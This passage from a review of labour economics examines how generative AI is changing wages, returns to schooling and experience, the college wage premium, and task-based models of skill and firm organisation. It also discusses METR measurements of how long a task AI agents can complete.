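To avoid this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat every top-coded wage as a minimum and assume that log wages follow a bell curve around the value the equation predicts. When they instead use the new Census figures as reported, the change in the return to schooling shrinks from −0.55 to −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The schooling result therefore depends on how one treats the wages of about a tenth of the workers in exposed occupations.

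They have a good argument for their method. Under the new rule, everyone above the limit in a given month is assigned the same wage in the data, so a surgeon and a sales manager look identical and nobody can tell whether schooling still raises pay at the top. They also applied the old $2,884.61 limit to every month from 2018 to 2026, to keep the rule constant, and got −0.53. Limits of $2,500 and $2,000 gave −0.40 and −0.45. These checks rule out the change of rule as the cause of the fall, but they all still assume that the pay nobody observes follows a bell curve.

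Top-coding probably explains only part of the disagreement with Absawy. Taking the Census figures at face value removes the fall in the return to schooling but doesn't turn it into a clear rise. The studies also differ in other ways, including whether they allow the effect on experience to vary over a career.

### Where experience pays more

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis (2026) compares pay growth across 205 occupations. For each one, Davis measured the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn entry-level ones. The median premium is 40 percent. It is below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners and above 100 percent for lawyers, credit analysts and insurance underwriters.

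Across all 205 occupations, AI exposure had no relationship with wage growth after 2022. A relationship appeared when Davis let the effect of exposure vary with the experience premium, the extra pay experienced workers earn over beginners. In occupations with no premium, annual wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure. At the median premium it was 0.05 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and at the 90th percentile it was about 0.2 points higher. These estimates imply that exposure stops reducing wage growth where experienced workers earn roughly 50% more than beginners.

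Davis's explanation draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who treat a job as a bundle of tasks that require different levels of expertise. AI can now apply textbook knowledge, which is the expert part of a new graduate's job. The same work is routine for someone with fifteen years of practice, so handing it to AI frees time for harder problems.

This result agrees with the model of codified and tacit knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations, whereas the regression shows only that average pay grew faster in exposed occupations where the experience premium was high. That could happen without any change in the premium. The comparison also includes only entry-level and experienced workers, so it cannot show whether experience becomes more valuable early in a career and less valuable later.

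Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied an online labour market for freelancers and found that, in job categories more exposed to AI, clients gave less weight to education, experience and technical skills, and more weight to price. By the end of the period, cheaper workers were winning 7.9 percent more contracts in the most exposed categories, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The researchers can't fully rule out that clients were posting different kinds of jobs. Experience lost value in this market while it gained value in ordinary employment, perhaps because a client who hires a stranger for one task has little use for judgment that takes years with the same organisation to develop.

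Schooling and experience are also harder to separate than Mincer's equation implies. David Deming followed American workers up to age 60 and found that the college wage premium grows from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at age 55. Graduates move into professional jobs where wages rise more with each year of tenure, so part of the return to a degree is faster wage growth. The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the College Premium Change over a Career?* (2026) points out that the exact pattern depends on how one measures earnings.

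If Deming is right, a fall in the return to schooling may understate or overstate the damage, depending on how pay grows with experience. In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the return to experience at three years rose by 0.43 log points for workers with at least an associate degree and by 0.30 for everyone else. A graduate who enters an occupation exposed to AI may therefore start on lower pay but catch up faster. However, this projection has the same weakness as Mincer's use of a single census, since it assumes stable prices for skills and those prices are changing.

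### The fall in the college wage premium

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín studied the wage gap between all graduates and all non-graduates, across all occupations. According to their abstract, which appears in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, this premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. These are differences in log wages, so graduates went from earning 87 percent more than non-graduates to earning 78 percent more. According to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026), an account of the paper for borrowers, the premium is back at its mid-1990s level.

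The graduate wage premium had been flat for years, then fell by 5.1 log points in four years, which looks like a break from the plateau. In the race model, this fall means that the supply of graduates outgrew the demand for them by about 2.1 log points a year (5.1 × 1.62 / 4), if the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers is 1.62. Supply grew by 1.96 log points a year between 1999 and 2017. If it kept that pace, relative demand for graduates must have fallen slightly. With an elasticity of 6, the more recent estimate by Bengali and colleagues, demand would have fallen by nearly 6 log points a year. Azar and colleagues did the same kind of accounting on data going back to 1914 and found no earlier period of sustained decline in relative demand.

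To estimate AI's share of the fall, they scored occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. The average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 in 2022 and the average non-graduate's 0.302. By 2026, a score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with log wages 0.086 lower. Multiplying this by the difference in scores, 0.171, gives 0.015, a little over a quarter of the 0.051 fall. They put the share at roughly 28 percent, and The College Investor reports 28 to 32 percent.

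The calculation assumes that exposure lowers pay equally for graduates and non-graduates, and that AI caused all the slower wage growth in exposed occupations. Azar and colleagues call their results noncausal. Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract, doubts that AI is driving the change at all but gives no reason.

Even at face value, the estimate leaves about 70 percent of the fall unexplained. Real hourly pay fell by about 2 percent for graduates and rose by 3.3 percent for everyone else, so roughly three fifths of the narrowing came from gains among non-graduates. It is not obvious why AI would raise pay for construction workers and janitors. A shortage of people willing to do such work would be a simpler explanation.

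### Rival explanations

Employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, so those who remain may not be typical. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the share of workers under 30 fell by 1.4 percentage points in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones, although average schooling did not change.

The direction of the bias depends on which workers are missing from the sample. If companies hire fewer beginners and pick the best applicants, the average beginner is better than before. That should raise starting pay and flatten the early pay profile, so the true steepening would be larger than the estimate. If companies hire as before but let weaker workers go in their first few years, those who reach year three are stronger on average, and the profile looks steeper even if the value of experience has not changed. Davis cites Dallas Fed research that points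 to low hiring rather than layoffs as the cause, which makes the first case more likely.

Starting pay also appears to be lower in occupations more exposed to AI. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th. After AI arrived, average wages were 4.9 percent lower in the more exposed occupations, and starting wages were 10.8 percent lower. An earlier version, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), found that starting pay at exposed firms fell by 6.3 percent for junior workers and 5.9 percent for mid-level ones, so the drop may not be specific to beginners.

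Studies of exposed occupations also miss graduates who never found work in one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, tracks graduates by major instead. For new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Their schooling lost much more value than comparisons within occupations would suggest.

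A weaker economy could produce some of these results without AI. Exposed occupations are more sensitive to economic conditions, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes, and ChatGPT arrived while interest rates were rising and technology companies were laying people off. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that exposed jobs began deteriorating before the release. Demand for graduates had already slowed, and Katz finds that American wage inequality has narrowed modestly over the past decade, a period mostly before generative AI.

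Levy Yeyati and colleagues deal with part of this problem by basing their estimates on pay differences between coworkers, so a downturn that lowers everyone's pay in an occupation does not affect them. Leaving out computer and mathematical occupations changes the schooling estimate only to −0.49. Before the release, the return to schooling followed the same path in both groups, and falsely dating the shock to January 2020, just before the pandemic, gives an effect of −0.02. Evidence for the late-career fall in the return to experience is weaker, because there are signs that this return had started to change before 2022.

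Three of their other results fit the AI explanation less well. One is that the effect on schooling does not grow as more workplaces adopt AI. It was −0.91 in the first year after the release, when few workplaces had adopted it, −0.12 in the third, when many more had, and −1.01 in the most recent data. The yearly estimates are noisy, but the effect of a spreading technology should not be smallest in the third year.

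The return to schooling also fell in occupations with little exposure. In the second-lowest quarter of occupations by exposure, it dropped by 0.49 log points relative to the lowest quarter, nearly as much as in the most exposed quarter. The gap between the two lowest quarters had been narrowing before ChatGPT, so the researchers treat the drop as an older trend. They are probably right, but that means returns to schooling were already slipping in these jobs for reasons other than AI. The experience result does not have this problem, since the early-career rise is clear only in the most exposed group and close to zero in the less exposed ones.

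The estimates also depend on the kind of AI. The Felten index combines ten applications, and the researchers rebuilt it using one at a time. The return to schooling fell by 0.70 log points with exposure to image generation, but by only 0.14 with exposure to language modelling, the ability behind ChatGPT, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. The theoretical model implies the opposite pattern, because language models are the more obvious source of codified knowledge. However, the two scores are strongly correlated across occupations, and the researchers call the exercise exploratory. The early rise in the return to experience also appears with the language-modelling score, at +0.33, but it nearly disappears, to +0.06, with the task-based measure of exposure that Azar and colleagues used for the college premium.

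## Many skills, many tasks and easier entry into skilled jobs

Most studies of pay since 2022 sort occupations by their exposure to AI, but pay can change very differently in two equally exposed occupations. The best evidence of this comes from computers, because economists have followed their effects for decades.

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and compiled inventories. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) estimate what had happened to both groups by 2018, adjusting hourly wages for inflation.

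| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Wage, 1980 | Wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number nearly tripled. Mincer's equation cannot explain this. If skill has one price, as the equation assumes, a fall in demand for routine skill should have affected both groups the same way.

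### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that economists should study what workers do as well as how skilled they are. They described jobs as sets of tasks and argued that computers replaced people in tasks that follow explicit rules. Acemoglu and Autor later built a theory of wages on this idea, known as the task approach. In their theory, firms give each task to whichever workers or machines do it most cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it lose part of their share of output, which lowers their pay, but production also becomes cheaper, which can raise demand for their remaining work. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe automation in such models as "first-order bad, second-order okay" for workers.

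This approach still predicts the same result for both kinds of clerk, because both lost routine tasks. Autor and Thompson add two assumptions. The first is that tasks come in bundles, so anyone who takes a job must do every task in it that machines don't do. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. The second is that a worker can do every task up to a certain level of expertise and none above it, so expertise raises pay partly by keeping less expert workers out of the job.

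Automating routine tasks removed the easier part of accounting clerks' work and left mostly problem solving. For inventory clerks, it removed the harder part and left counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people could do that work, and the wage fell as they entered the occupation.

Suppose a job in a claims office has two equally important tasks. Entering data takes one month of training and settling disputes takes twelve, and the job requires the average of the two. One in ten of the people who qualify takes the job, and a 1 percent rise in their number lowers the wage by a quarter of a percent. (This corresponds to a demand elasticity of 4, which Autor and Thompson use in their numerical exercises.)

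| | Training required | Qualified, out of 1,000 | In the job | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.5 months | 400 | 40 | $25.00 |
| AI enters the data | 12 months | 250 | 25 | $28.12 |
| AI settles the disputes | 1 month | 900 | 90 | $20.41 |

AI takes over one of the two tasks in both cases, so an exposure score that counts tasks would be the same. The example leaves out the extra output each worker can produce with the tool, which would raise the wage in both cases.

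Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations, using the words in official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. A word that is rare in everyday writing and appears mainly in one field usually indicates specialised work. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

Wages rose, relative to other occupations, where the lost tasks needed little expertise, and fell where they needed a lot. Employment fell in the first group and rose in the second. Apart from any change in expertise, losing tasks reduced an occupation's employment but not its wages. Autor and Thompson conclude that a change in the number of tasks works like a shift in demand for the occupation, and a change in required expertise like a shift in the supply of people who can do it.

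These are average wages, so part of the fall in inventory clerks' wages may reflect less skilled people joining the occupation rather than lower pay for those already there. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because companies needed fewer of them once each could keep more books. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming that demand for each occupation's output responds strongly to its price.

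### Which tasks AI takes over

In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that its effect on wages depends on which tasks it takes over as well as how many. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested this with hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. Wages rose where AI took over the less skilled tasks, as with human resources specialists who no longer handle the paperwork, and fell where AI could do the expert tasks, as with junior software engineers.

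Other accounts of the study are more cautious about wages. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, report only that advertised wages did not rise where automation lowered the expertise required. Steele and Cruz describe the increase in the other occupations over two and a half years as slight. The evidence that pay rises when AI removes easy tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that pay falls when AI removes hard ones.

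Job postings measure how many people companies want to hire, so the study cannot test the prediction about employment directly. The 6.1 percent decline may also reflect expectations about AI. Postings fell more in countries with strict employment protection, and the researchers think companies there hesitated to hire people they might later be unable to dismiss.

### When AI changes which skill matters

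A person can be good at analysing records and bad at dealing with clients. Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* models workers with a separate skill for each kind of task, whereas Autor and Thompson place all expertise on a single scale. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend the time on the others, so the effect on their pay depends on how good they are at the remaining tasks.

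Suppose two analysts handle cases that each need a records check and a client meeting. The records specialist takes one hour for the check and three for the meeting, while the client specialist takes three hours for the check and one for the meeting. Both finish two cases in an eight-hour day and earn the same. If AI takes over the records checks, the client specialist finishes eight cases a day and the records specialist 2.7. If the larger supply of finished cases halves the price per case, the client specialist's pay doubles and the records specialist's falls by a third, even though both finish more cases than before.

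*How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) describes how Freund and Mann applied their model to large language models. They used large language models to group about 20,000 tasks into 38 clusters, based on the skills the tasks need. Other economists' research suggested that AI was most likely to automate the "processing and analyzing records" cluster, so Freund and Mann estimated what would happen to wages if AI did all of it.

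Average pay rises in occupations that involve a lot of this work, such as financial analysis. People who are good with records but not with clients tend to change jobs and earn less, while those who were weaker at records tend to stay and earn more. The people who gain the most are those with strong communication skills who move into these occupations and previously lacked the skill with records to do so.

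On Autor and Thompson's ladder, removing a skilled task would lower the wage. In Freund and Mann's model, the wage does not fall, because the remaining work requires a different skill and the people who move into the job are better at it. However, they find this average gain only at moderate exposure, not for highly exposed workers. They also estimate that skill at processing information varies more between people than skill at routine physical work, so AI could cause more people to change jobs than earlier machines did.

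Espinal Maya tried to estimate separate prices for different skills from the pay of 105,517 Colombian workers in 2024. Among workers in formal jobs, the reward for skills that AI should amplify, such as judgment and communication, was higher where estimated AI adoption was higher, while among informal workers it was lower. The survey did not record AI use, so Espinal Maya estimated adoption from the share of formal jobs, education, income and the share of large firms. Employers in sectors that score highly on those measures may pay more for judgment and communication for reasons unrelated to AI.

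### Productivity against scarcity

A tool that raises output in skilled occupations may also make them easier to enter. Hosseini and Lichtinger call the result a race between productivity and scarcity. For example, AI guidance might let nurse practitioners do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician. Physicians could then treat more patients but would face more competition.

In their model, workers can enter an occupation only if they meet its expertise requirement, and everyone in it earns the same wage. The following formula approximates the change in that wage.

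**change in ln w ≈ [(σ − 1) × P − s × N/L] / (σ + ε)**

P is the share of working time that AI saves, and N is the extra share of the workforce that now qualifies. L is the occupation's share of total employment, s is the fraction of newly qualified people who take the job, and ε measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to the wage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily the economy replaces one occupation's output with another's.

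Hosseini and Lichtinger's averages are 0.17 for P and 0.11 for N, and they set σ to 5. Suppose that 40 percent of the workforce already qualified for an occupation, that newly qualified people choose it as often as those who already qualified, and that ε is 1. Then s/L is 1/0.4, and the wage changes by (4 × 0.17 − 0.11/0.4) / 6, a rise of about 7 log points. The time saved raises the wage by 11 points, and the extra competition lowers it by nearly 5.

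To measure P and N, they started with 19,265 task descriptions covering 923 occupations in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate the expertise each task needs on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings into months of training. The lowest level corresponds to about a week and the highest to five years.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 judge which tasks AI could do almost entirely, and they removed those 4,107 tasks from the jobs. They then had it rate every task again, assuming the worker had a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks in the second-highest category of expertise fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. To estimate the time saved, they used an earlier set of task ratings and halved the result to be cautious.

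The ratings show why exposure scores can mislead. AI could automate about 30 percent of a university teaching assistant's tasks and about 30 percent of an aerospace engineer's. For teaching assistants, those tasks include expert work such as grading, so automating them raises the share of the workforce able to do the job by nearly 30 percentage points. For aerospace engineers, the tasks are mostly paperwork, so automating them hardly changes the share of the workforce able to do the job.

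Hosseini and Lichtinger then let workers move between occupations until wages settled. The table gives their results, with the 90-10 ratios calculated from the log wage gaps they report.

| | Variance of log wages | 90-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.17 |
| Easier entry only | 0.187 | 2.90 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.88 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.46 |

When AI both saves time and makes occupations easier to enter, inequality between occupations rises, because AI saves the most time in the most expert occupations and few new people can enter them. If AI cuts the training an occupation needs from four years to three, the wage stays high because hardly anyone has between three and four years of training. Competition from new entrants mostly affects occupations in the middle and upper middle of the range. Workers in low-paid occupations save little time, but their wages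 rise a little when others leave for better jobs.

The researchers estimate that the two forces are close in strength, so modest changes to the inputs could reverse the result. The model also leaves out that firms may replace workers with AI when it becomes cheap enough. When the researchers added this replacement, its effect on inequality ranged from a large increase to a decrease, depending on parameters that nobody has measured well.

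They separately studied easier retraining, holding productivity fixed. GPT-5 Nano estimated how long a worker in each of 94 occupational groups would need to retrain for each of the others. The average estimate was 1.15 years without AI and 0.89 years with it. The variance of log wages between occupations eventually fell from 0.208 to 0.190, or about 9 percent. Half of the fall came within five years and four fifths within nine.

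In this exercise, the number of lawyers more than doubles and their pay falls by 17 percent. Retail and food service lose workers, and wages there rise by about 5 percent. These are long-run results for one effect of AI, not forecasts for the professions.

### Simplification

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, distinguish three ways AI can affect a task. Augmentation makes everyone who does the task more productive. Automation hands the task to a machine. Simplification lowers the skill the task requires, so less skilled workers gain more.

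In their model, workers have five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and nobody is completely shut out of an occupation. Other things being equal, someone who falls short of a task's requirement by d steps on a seven-point scale produces exp(−0.044 × d²) times as much as someone who meets it. A worker one step short therefore produces 4 percent less, and a worker three steps short produces 33 percent less. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, output rises by 25 percent for the worker who was three steps short and by 4.5 percent for the worker who was one step short, but doesn't change for a fully qualified worker. Simplifying tasks therefore narrows the gap between workers in the same job, as the customer-support assistant did.

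The 0.044 comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a group of Americans since 1979 and records their early test scores, jobs and wages. Althoff and Reichardt used these records to estimate how much a mismatch between skills and tasks costs. Their model fits average wages by occupation and the growth of pay with age reasonably well, but it understates wage inequality. The ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile of wages is 1.84 in the model and 2.04 in the data.

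The survey has no information about what AI can do, so Althoff and Reichardt got those inputs from language models too. They asked Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and two OpenAI models how much time AI would save on each task, whether it could do the task alone and how far it would lower the skills required. The models answered for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25 percent of working time on average and can automate 22 percent of tasks. It most often lowers a skill requirement by one step.

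In the long run, the 90-10 wage ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress, 24 percent with moderate progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, with the largest gains at the bottom and gains close to zero at the 99th percentile. Augmentation and automation raise average wages. Inequality falls because of simplification, and would rise slightly without it.

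Simplification also changes the relative value of skills, with verbal skill losing the most and manual and mathematical skills keeping more of their value. When these results are matched to college majors, engineering and architecture fare better than law, political science and philosophy. Mincer's equation cannot show these differences because it has a single return to schooling.

All these results assume that everyone adopts AI. In surveys from 2024, more educated workers were more likely to use it than others in the same occupation. From this pattern, Althoff and Reichardt estimated that adoption costs 28 percent of output for workers with the lowest learning ability and 22 percent for those with the highest. With these costs included, the 90-10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and the average wage gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.

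Average pay is almost flat in that version, so some workers must earn less than they would have without AI. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because costs inferred from 2024 should fall as people learn to use the tools and companies reorganise around them. But it shows that inequality can fall without pay rising.

As a check on the ratings, Althoff and Reichardt examined the wording of American job advertisements. Before 2022, advertisements for occupations with higher simplification ratings followed the same trend as others. Afterwards, they used less specialised language, and by early 2026 the difference had reached 0.4 standard deviations. This is good evidence that employers now describe these jobs as needing less expertise, but it does not show that the people they hire have less expertise.

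Their comparison with radiologists is less convincing. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of American radiologists grew by 23 percent and their wages by 30 percent, while employment across all occupations grew by 10 percent and wages by 37 percent. Simplification would produce this pattern of rising employment and lagging pay. But radiologists must have a medical degree and years of specialist training whatever software they use, so easier scan reading cannot have opened the profession to less qualified people. The model leaves out licensing rules, which limit entry to many of the best-paid jobs.

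### Why the two models disagree

Both models imply that lower skill requirements reduce inequality. They differ on whether other effects outweigh this, partly because they measure different things. Hosseini and Lichtinger measure only inequality between occupations. In their model, everyone in an occupation earns the same, so when a tool helps weaker workers catch up with their colleagues, there is no pay gap to narrow. Althoff and Reichardt also include inequality within occupations, which simplification affects directly. Inequality could therefore rise between occupations while falling overall.

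The models also treat the best-paid jobs differently. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, workers who do not meet an occupation's requirements cannot enter it, so a very demanding occupation stays closed to almost everyone even after AI makes it easier. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, underqualified workers can do any job, but less well, so each reduction in requirements brings more competition, even in the best-paid jobs. Althoff and Reichardt also use 93 broad occupational groups, while Hosseini and Lichtinger use 923 narrow occupations. In the broad groups, a small profession with scarce skills, such as surgery, is combined with other occupations.

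The assumed elasticity of substitution between occupations, σ, matters as much as either of these. Althoff and Reichardt set it to 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates, while Hosseini and Lichtinger use 5. When σ is high, customers easily replace one occupation's output with another's, so an occupation that becomes more productive attracts much more business and its wage rises. When σ is low, the extra output mostly lowers its price. In the earlier example, time savings and easier entry together raised the wage by about 7 log points with σ at 5. With σ at 1.57, they lower it by about 7 log points.

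A higher value makes sense for narrow occupations, which are closer substitutes than broad groups are. But Hosseini and Lichtinger describe 5 only as a standard value, and they cite estimates of 1.4 to 2 for the substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. Their finding that the productivity effect outweighs the competing effect therefore depends heavily on a value they did not estimate.

The ratings also differ. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, time savings rise steeply with expertise, while in Althoff and Reichardt's simulation the productivity gains spread fairly evenly across the wage distribution. Different language models gave similar ratings of how much expertise tasks need today, and these ratings match other measures of skill. This supports the ratings of current requirements but is little evidence of how far AI will lower them. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that these judgments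 are hard to validate.

Wages since 2022 fit the equalising result somewhat better. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI should at first widen the wage gap between occupations if productivity rises quickly and entry takes years to respond. Instead, the American college premium has fallen, and Azar and colleagues found that pay in highly exposed occupations, which tend to pay well, has lagged behind pay elsewhere. But much of that change may have other causes, and many workplaces have barely begun to use AI.

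Direct evidence of easier entry is mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Gustavo de Souza's study of Brazilian software records, which found that AI used in production increased the employment of young and less skilled workers by enabling them to do complex tasks. In the United States, Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that average schooling in occupations exposed to AI had not changed since ChatGPT's release. If AI had already opened these occupations to less qualified people, average schooling should have started to fall.

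## When AI can do a whole job

In the models so far, every unit of output needs a worker. A better tool may narrow or widen the gap between two analysts, but the firm still needs an analyst to get a report. If an AI agent can write the report alone, the firm can compare the analyst's wage with the price of the agent. The analyst's pay then depends on both what the analyst produces and what the firm would lose by switching to the agent.

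### How far agents had come by late 2026

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people need, so a model may finish a five-hour task in minutes. Most of the tasks are in software.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

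The estimates are noisy for long time horizons. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks METR (2026) used took people eight hours or more. Equal increases in task length also aren't equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

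For wages, it matters more that these tasks have checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the result. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgment, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

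Agents also do less well on ordinary work than on benchmarks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a horizon of a few hours inside the company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

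An agent that often fails does not fully replace a worker. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes one. If the agent fails half the time and the person then does the whole task, the firm needs an average of 1 + ½ × 8 = 5 hours of human work per task. If the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, the firm needs 1.4 hours. The firm needs fewer workers for the same number of tasks, but it still needs some. The agent's price limits what a worker can earn only when the firm can do without that worker.

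### Firms in which AI can be an adviser or a worker

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models both kinds of AI in the same economy. It starts from Luis Garicano's theory of firms, in which less knowledgeable people handle routine cases and pass hard ones up to someone who knows more.

Each person has a level of knowledge z, which is the share of cases that person can solve alone. Suppose that z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that everyone can take on one case a day, and that each solved case earns the firm $100. A worker who is stuck can ask an adviser, and each request takes half of the adviser's day. A worker with knowledge z asks for help on a share 1 − z of cases, so one adviser can support

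**n(z) = 1 / (½ × (1 − z))**

workers. That is two workers who can solve nothing, or eight who can solve three quarters of their cases.

Because firms compete, a worker earns the value of the cases solved minus the cost of the adviser's time. Without AI, everyone with knowledge below 0.764 becomes a worker and everyone above it becomes an adviser, and the least knowledgeable workers get the least knowledgeable advisers. An adviser at 0.764 earns $81.40 a day. The least knowledgeable worker always asks for help, so their case brings in $76.40 on average and uses $40.70 of the adviser's time, which leaves a wage of $35.70. The most knowledgeable person advises about 8.5 workers who each earn $81.40, solves every case they bring, and keeps $18.60 per worker, or about $158 in total.

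Now suppose an AI can solve 42.5 percent of cases and there is more computing power than people can use. If the AI can only give advice, some computing power stays idle, so its price falls to zero. A worker who relies on the AI solves 42.5 percent of cases and earns $42.50, regardless of knowledge. Roughly the least knowledgeable tenth of people choose to do this, and their pay rises. Advisers then have fewer workers to support, so the most knowledgeable people earn slightly less.

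If the AI can also take on cases by itself, it earns $42.50 a day doing so, and that becomes its daily rental price. A person with the same knowledge used to earn $57.50, because knowing more meant using less of an adviser's time. That person now earns $42.50, because a firm can rent a perfect replacement.

The most knowledgeable person stops advising people and instead supervises about 3.5 agents, solving every case. Each agent costs $42.50 and leaves $57.50, so the supervisor earns about $200 (3.48 × $57.50). The least knowledgeable person's wage falls to about $27 because of competition with agents and worse advice. The best advisers have moved to supervising agents, and the remaining adviser solves 53 percent of cases instead of 76 percent.

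The table gives daily wages under these assumptions, and adds a more capable AI that solves 85 percent of cases.

| | Person who solves nothing alone | Person who solves 90% | Person who solves everything | Highest wage ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36 | $114 | $158 | 4.4 |
| AI advises only, solves 42.5% | $43 | $109 | $156 | 3.7 |
| AI works alone, solves 42.5% | $27 | $165 | $200 | 7.5 |
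| AI advises only, solves 85% | $85 | $94 | $124 | 1.5 |
| AI works alone, solves 85% | $43 | $103 | $200 | 4.7 |

AI that only advises favours the least knowledgeable people, while AI that works alone favours the most knowledgeable. Total output is always higher with AI that works alone, because all the computing power is used. In this example, the weaker version raises total wages by half a percent if it only advises. If it works alone, it raises them by about 10 percent, but about three in five people earn less than before.

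Who gains from AI changes as it improves. Someone who solves 90 percent of cases gains a lot from agents that solve 42.5 percent, but earns less than before AI once agents solve 85 percent. The least knowledgeable do worse with weak agents and better with strong ones, since a strong agent also gives them good advice that costs less than an expert's. Ide and Talamàs prove that the person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always loses when the AI can work alone. If the AI can solve everything, even the most knowledgeable lose. Ide and Talamàs also cite a textbook example by Pancs in which machines as able as the most able humans eliminate inequality in labour income.

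This helps explain why most experiments found that AI narrowed gaps, since most tested tools that gave advice. For evidence of AI as a co-worker, Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues, who found that postings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release while postings for executives rose. The pattern fits the model, but postings don't measure wages, and interest rates were rising at the same time, which may also have affected hiring.

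The model also oversimplifies what AI knows by assuming that an AI can solve every case below a certain difficulty and none above it. Real agents can write difficult programs but fail at judgments that people find fairly easy, so a person who knows less overall may still catch an agent's mistakes. Most products also fall between the two extremes. Ide and Talamàs mention Harvey, legal software that can review documents but cannot meet clients or argue in court.

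### How copying limits the price of a skill

Becker and Mincer could assume that a skill stays with its owner. Books copied codified knowledge, but each reader still had to spend time learning it, and higher pay rewarded that investment. Tacit knowledge was even harder to copy. An AI system can learn some of both kinds from examples, and a firm can then run as many copies as its computing power allows, with no further years of training. Ide and Talamàs describe this as knowledge that machines can codify and people still can't.

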